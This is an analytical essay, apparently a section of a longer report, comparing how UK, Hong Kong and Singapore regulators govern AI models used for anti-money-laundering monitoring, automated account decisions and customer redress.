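In its *15th Report*, published on 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see approach". It concluded that regulators "are not doing enough" to manage the risks of AI, and that the public could suffer serious harm as a result (Jones, *Financial services exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks*, 2026). Its concerns about consumers included fraud, unexplained AI decisions and financial exclusion (Plenitude Consulting, *Treasury Committee report explores AI in Financial Services*, 2026). It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules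 apply to AI and what senior managers must do. It also asked for stress tests based on AI-driven market shocks, and for the Treasury to put major AI and cloud providers under direct oversight.

Breeden rejected the charge on 1 April. She listed the model risk principles, the surveys, roundtables with firms and work on AI agents, and said the Bank was already running scenarios for AI-related shocks. Most of her examples concern the stability of the financial system, the Bank's main responsibility. Thousands of wrongly held payments would not threaten that stability, so the consumer side is left to the FCA. The FCA replied by pointing to the Consumer Duty, the senior managers' regime, its sandbox and a forthcoming review led by one of its executives, Sheldon Mills, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

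The committee has since got some of what it asked for. The Treasury placed Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle under the new oversight regime, which was due to begin in July 2026. That month the FCA published its review of AI in retail finance, which Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) linked to the MPs' criticism. It also called for tougher rules as AI agents spread, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). The FCA is now planning a framework for agents that would cover their identity, the authority customers delegate to them and accountability for their actions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

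In October the FCA also published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026), the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. This supports the committee's view that existing rules had not been enough by themselves. Examples help firms that want to improve, but they are a weaker tool than the comprehensive guidance the MPs wanted, because a firm can always say its own case is different.

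### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR's general ban on important decisions made solely by software. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that ban, with effect from 5 February 2026. A UK firm may now make such decisions on most of the legal grounds for processing personal data, including its own legitimate interests, unless it uses sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. It must tell the customer about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

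The Act created a simpler legal ground for certain recognised purposes, including preventing crime. A firm relying on it does not have to weigh its interests against the customer's, but cannot use it for an important decision made solely by software. A bank may therefore use this ground to scan payments for scams, but if its software closes an account by itself, the bank needs another ground and usually has to consider whether the closure is fair to the customer.

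The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a token approval does not remove the safeguards, much as in the EU. It is uncertain whether a payment hold is important enough for the safeguards to apply. A hold that delays a house deposit probably is, but one that delays a birthday present is not.

For contracts made since 28 April 2026, a bank that closes a customer's account must generally give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and a specific explanation. Exceptions apply where the bank suspects serious crime, so a customer whom a model wrongly identifies as a money mule may receive neither.

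An honest customer whose payment was held up can still complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation for losses and distress. This takes far longer than refunding a scam victim, who should normally have their money within five business days. The bank usually has fifteen business days just to answer the complaint.

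## Hong Kong and Singapore: one authority gives both signals

British payment firms answer to different authorities for refunds, model risk and the treatment of customers. Hong Kong and Singapore each have one authority that handles most of these matters. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) act as central banks, supervise the banks and enforce AML rules against them. Each urges banks to use AI against financial crime and also writes the guidance on controlling its risks.

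### A study, a plan and a deadline

On 9 September 2024 the HKMA sent its circular *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring of Suspicious Activities* (2024) to the chief executives of all the banks it supervises. It told banks with significant operations in Hong Kong that they "should give due consideration" to using AI in their money-laundering monitoring. These banks were to study whether this was feasible, given their present and likely future risks, and draw up a plan based on the result. Their boards had to approve the study and the plan, and the banks had to submit both by the end of March 2025, though the HKMA said it would settle the exact timing with each bank.

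The HKMA expected large banks to study AI and plan for it, but not necessarily to adopt it. A bank that chose AI only had to carry out its plan. The circular was not legislation, so a bank could also conclude that AI did not suit it, but this would have been awkward to tell the HKMA in writing, because the same circular said that AI systems "have proved to be more effective and efficient" than the usual rules.

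The HKMA also planned a forum in November 2024 for banks and technology firms to share their experience, and set up a team, supported by an outside consultant, to give banks technical guidance and supervisory feedback. Banks could reach the team through the HKMA's existing sandbox, where they try new technology under supervision, or its chatroom for early questions. This was more practical help than the American agencies had offered in 2018. FinCEN's plan to count effective use of AI in a bank's favour is still a proposal.

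### The HKMA's case for AI

The HKMA gave its reasons in an annex, *What are the benefits of artificial intelligence in monitoring suspicious activities?* (2024). Fixed rules mostly cover a customer's payments over a set day, week or month. A learned model can also use older payments, past alerts and intelligence from the police or other banks, and the bank can retrain it faster than staff can write and tune a new rule. The model's assessment replaces the first rounds of staff review. One investigator can then review the whole customer relationship, which the Dutch central bank found missing in many of bunq's files.

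The annex contains no figures. Its main evidence is that banks using AI have raised their conversion rate, the share of alerts that end in a suspicious transaction report, "without compromising system effectiveness". It is much harder to establish that effectiveness has not suffered than that the conversion rate has risen.

Suppose a bank's rules raise 6,000 alerts a month and 300 of them end in a report, a conversion rate of 5%. A new model raises 2,000 alerts, of which 240 end in a report, or 12%. If each alert takes twenty minutes to review, staff save about 1,330 hours a month. But the bank now reports 60 fewer customers a month, who may be launderers it no longer notices or honest people it used to report to be on the safe side. If the supervisor mainly asks about the conversion rate, the bank has little reason to find out which they are.

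The HKMA treats false positives as a waste of staff time. That is fair for an alert that an analyst closes in ten minutes, but it leaves out the effect on a customer whose account the bank restricts during the review.

### Hong Kong's guidance on the risks

The HKMA had published its cautions earlier, in several places. In its general principles on AI, issued in November 2019, it made the board and senior managers accountable for what AI systems decide. It called for rigorous validation before use, preferably involving someone independent of the developers, and for an appropriate level of explainability, so that a bank cannot excuse a bad decision by calling its model a black box. It also said banks should keep monitoring their models and control their vendors.

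A few days later the HKMA issued separate principles on consumer protection, which cover big data analytics as well as AI. Gibson Dunn (2024) describes them as the basis for further guidance on generative AI issued in August 2024. Under the 2019 text, customers should be able to ask about a decision and request a review, and banks should explain, where appropriate, the data and factors behind the decision. The phrase "where appropriate" gives banks a good deal of discretion when the decision concerns suspected money laundering. The 2024 additions apply to generative AI that deals directly with customers, such as chatbots, according to *HKMA Enhanced Consumer Protection in the Use of GenAI by Authorized Institutions* (2024). They do not cover a model that scores accounts in the background, although such a model can harm a customer more than a chatbot can.

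In February 2024, HKMA (2024) promised practical advice on the responsible use of AI in AML screening and monitoring. The guidance closest to the September circular followed in April. HKMA's *Thematic Review of Transaction Monitoring Systems and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered how banks design, run and improve their monitoring systems, including data quality, thresholds, governance and periodic review.

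The September circular cites the 2019 principles as background, noting that some banks have adopted AI since then, and refers to the April review in a footnote. But the only condition it attaches to a bank's plan concerns dependencies such as the data requirements in the recent guidance. It does not direct the board to approve a validation plan along with the launch plan, or to decide how many honest customers the model may flag. A careful bank would do both because the 2019 principles still apply, but a bank in a hurry could submit a complete answer without doing either.

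Some of the texts also conflict in ways that a bank has to resolve itself. The HKMA gives fast retraining as one argument for AI, but retraining changes the model, so somebody independent should check it before it goes live. A bank could resolve this by agreeing limits on error rates in advance, and could make up for the lost rounds of human review by mixing old cases into the live alerts.

### What followed in Hong Kong

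The circular remains in force, but the HKMA does not seem to have published how many banks submitted plans, how many of them adopted AI, or how the number and quality of their reports changed.

Its later work has mostly been about AI in general. In October 2026 it announced a framework called ART (accountability, resilience and trust), which Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026) describes as a response to banks' accelerating use of AI. A paper on agentic AI followed. Lai's *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the industry welcomed the paper but that smaller banks may struggle with model governance.

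The HKMA is also building a toolkit to help banks and supervisors judge whether a particular use of AI is reliable. Its partners are the BIS Innovation Hub, which ran the Hertha simulation, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi central bank. The HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, said in September that they would test a prototype the following quarter and hoped to launch the toolkit early in 2027, as the news agency 香港中通社 reported in *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026). A shared test would be better than each bank choosing its own, but it would arrive about two years after the deadline for the banks' plans.

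In November 2026 the HKMA's head of enforcement and AML, whose division issued the 2024 circular, said the HKMA was studying whether it could use AI agents itself to trace digital-asset transactions, according to 智通财经's *香港金管局研用代理式AI追踪数字资产交易 以应对洗钱风险* (2026). Digital assets move quickly, across borders and under pseudonyms, so the authorities have trouble stopping or recovering criminal money.

### Singapore's guidelines

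MAS too started from general principles, publishing a set on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. In 2024 it reviewed how selected banks manage their AI models and published its findings in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*. These banks generally had independent staff validate their riskier AI before use, while colleagues of the developers reviewed the rest.

On 13 November 2025 MAS proposed turning such practices into expectations for the whole industry. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), a reprint of the announcement, lists four areas: oversight, risk management systems, controls over the life cycle of an AI system, and the skills and capacity to use it. In practice a firm would do the following:

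- The board and senior managers would set the firm's appetite for AI risk and make named people accountable. A firm with a lot of exposure to AI would also need an oversight group drawn from several departments.
- The firm would identify where it uses AI and keep an inventory of it.
- It would rate how much each use matters (MAS calls this risk materiality) by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it.
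- It would apply controls in proportion to that rating, from data management and fairness through testing and human oversight to monitoring and changes after launch.

The rating determines how much other work is required, so firms argued about it. ASIFMA (2026), which represents banks and securities firms in Asia, objected to making complexity one of the main factors. The objection has some merit, and the American OCC lets banks rank uses by consequence instead. But complexity matters for testing, so a bank could base the amount of evidence it needs on impact and the type of evidence on complexity.

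MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and a firm remains accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Hogan Lovells notes that "all financial institutions" in the draft included payment firms, which Britain's model risk principles leave out.

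The MAS guidelines on AI risk management do not apply yet. The draft offered one transition period of twelve months, according to Mondaq. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the final text has two dates. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, the guidelines on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capability by 7 October 2028. Firms will therefore have to list and rate their models a year before MAS expects them to meet its standards for testing them. That order is logical, but a year between the two steps is long for a bank that already knows about its AML model.

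Breaking the guidelines of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is not an offence, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's assessment of the firm's risk. American supervisors now threaten much less when firms don't follow their guidance.

### Singapore's promotion of AI against financial crime

On 18 November 2026, six weeks after the guidelines, MAS's chairman announced three "National AI Missions" for finance, including financial crime prevention and safe transactions by AI agents (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*). MAS is carrying out this work with a new Future of Finance Institute, which aims to speed up the adoption of financial technology (MAS, 2026, *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance*).

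MAS also promotes data sharing. In April 2024 it launched COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can share information about business customers who show several warning signs of serious financial crime, such as the misuse of shell companies. Hong Kong's banks have similar arrangements, and the HKMA's annex lists them among the sources AI systems can learn from.

Sharing information helps because a launderer with accounts at five banks looks ordinary to each one. It can also spread a mistake. If the first bank wrongly suspects a trading company and shares the suspicion, the second bank's model may raise the company's score, leading that bank to report it too. The two reports look like independent evidence, though both come from one bank's guess. Banks should record where each signal came from, and should not train a model on labels that other banks' suspicions helped to produce.

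MAS links its encouragement of AI to its caution about it more closely than the HKMA did in 2024. In March 2026 it published a handbook on managing AI risk, written with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. The release, reprinted by Mondo Visione, describes the same industry programme as a foundation for further joint work on AI risk. A bank that joins the programme will at least hear both the encouragement and the caution. The drawback is that the firms help to write the standard by which MAS will later judge them.

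### One model in two cities

A hypothetical bank has subsidiaries in Hong Kong and Singapore and one machine-learning model for finding money mules. The Hong Kong board approved its study in February 2025. The Singapore subsidiary wants to launch the model in January 2027.

| Question | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Must the bank consider AI? | Yes, if its operations are significant, with a plan for the HKMA | No, though MAS strongly encourages it |
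| Who takes responsibility? | The board, which signs the study and the plan and answers for AI under the 2019 principles | The board and senior managers, with clear accountabilities from October 2027 |
| How important is the model? | The bank judges in proportion to its risks | Probably high, on impact and reliance |
| Who tests it before launch? | Preferably someone independent, under the 2019 principles | Under the 2024 review's good practice, independent validators; under the guidelines, by October 2028 |
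| Does someone explain it to customers? | Where appropriate | On request under the 2018 principles, but not so fully that people can exploit the model |
| May it close alerts alone? | The HKMA presents this as a benefit | Possible, but heavier reliance should raise the rating |

The Hong Kong subsidiary gets stronger encouragement to use machine learning, and its checks are older. Singapore's checks will be more detailed, but most of them will not yet apply when the model starts. A sensible group would write one validation file for both authorities, since the tests are the same. It would still have to choose an acceptable error rate itself, because neither authority sets one, and reconsider the Singapore materiality rating if staff later let the model close alerts by itself.

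### The privacy regulators

Each city also has a separate privacy regulator, which customers might expect to represent their interests. Suppose a Filipino domestic worker in Hong Kong collects HK$3,000 from each of twelve friends on payday and sends the HK$36,000 home in one transfer to save on fees. The model scores her as a likely money mule, and the bank restricts her account.

She can ask the bank for her personal data. Hong Kong's privacy law lets the bank withhold data if releasing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime, and a fraud team will usually say that it would. Hong Kong has no equivalent of the EU's limits on automated decisions. The Privacy Commissioner published a model framework for AI in 2024 that recommends closer human oversight for riskier uses. Like the EU's list, its examples of such uses include judging creditworthiness, but the framework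 is voluntary. She can also complain to the HKMA, which encouraged the bank to consider the model, but it cannot order the bank to compensate her.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) sets binding anti-money-laundering rules that let bank customers see and correct basic identity details and other facts they supplied. Banks don't have to show them the other records they keep to comply with those rules. The Personal Data Protection Commission enforces the general privacy law, but the MAS rules prevail where the two conflict. The commission can act if a bank leaks a customer's data, but it has much less power to address an unfair risk score.

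So neither city has a second authority that really acts as a check on the first over wrongly flagged customers. European data-protection authorities are slow, but customers there have an enforceable legal right.

### Does one authority remove the conflict?

A single authority does solve some problems. A bank in Hong Kong can ask the HKMA's team whether its tests are good enough and get an answer from the organization that will later examine it. An American bank with the same question has to work out an answer from FinCEN's doubts about model validation and bank supervisors' expectation that banks do it. A single authority can also consider both the money laundering that banks miss when they are cautious about machine learning and the damage they do when they use it carelessly.

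MAS promotes AI but still penalises financial institutions for weak money-laundering controls. In July 2025 it fined nine of them a total of S$27.45 million in connection with a S$3 billion money-laundering case. Among other failings, several had not properly reviewed transactions that their own systems had flagged, roughly as happened at bunq.

This arrangement is weaker for judging the technology than for judging the banks. The HKMA declared in 2024 that AI monitoring had proved better. If the banks' results were poor, it would have to report that its own advice had been wrong. An examiner will also hesitate to criticize a model that colleagues helped design, and the bank will certainly mention their help. Forums for sharing success stories do not correct this, because banks whose models failed seldom volunteer to speak.

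Because the HKMA supervises both banking and anti-money-laundering controls, outsiders cannot see some of the conflict between the two roles. If its AML division and its banking supervisors disagree about how long to spend validating a model, they can settle it in a meeting, and the bank gets a clear answer sooner. In the United States, FinCEN published its doubts about model risk management, so anyone could compare them with the bank supervisors' guidance.

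Publishing results would cost far less than splitting the authorities, and the American and British cases show that separate authorities can all overlook the wrongly blocked customer. The HKMA knows when each large bank planned to switch to AI, and the police know which accounts received money from scam victims, so together they could count mule accounts without relying on any bank's own alerts. Suppose the police trace stolen money to 1,000 accounts in the year before a group of banks switches, and the banks had already reported 300 of them. If the banks had reported 450 of the next year's 1,000, the models are probably finding more mule accounts. If the figure is still 300, the higher conversion rate has saved staff time and little else. Results from banks that have not yet switched would show whether the police or the criminals had changed their methods.

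The HKMA could publish, alongside those figures, the number of accounts that banks restricted and later released. Either privacy regulator would be well placed to check that number, since it has no stake in whether banks use AI.
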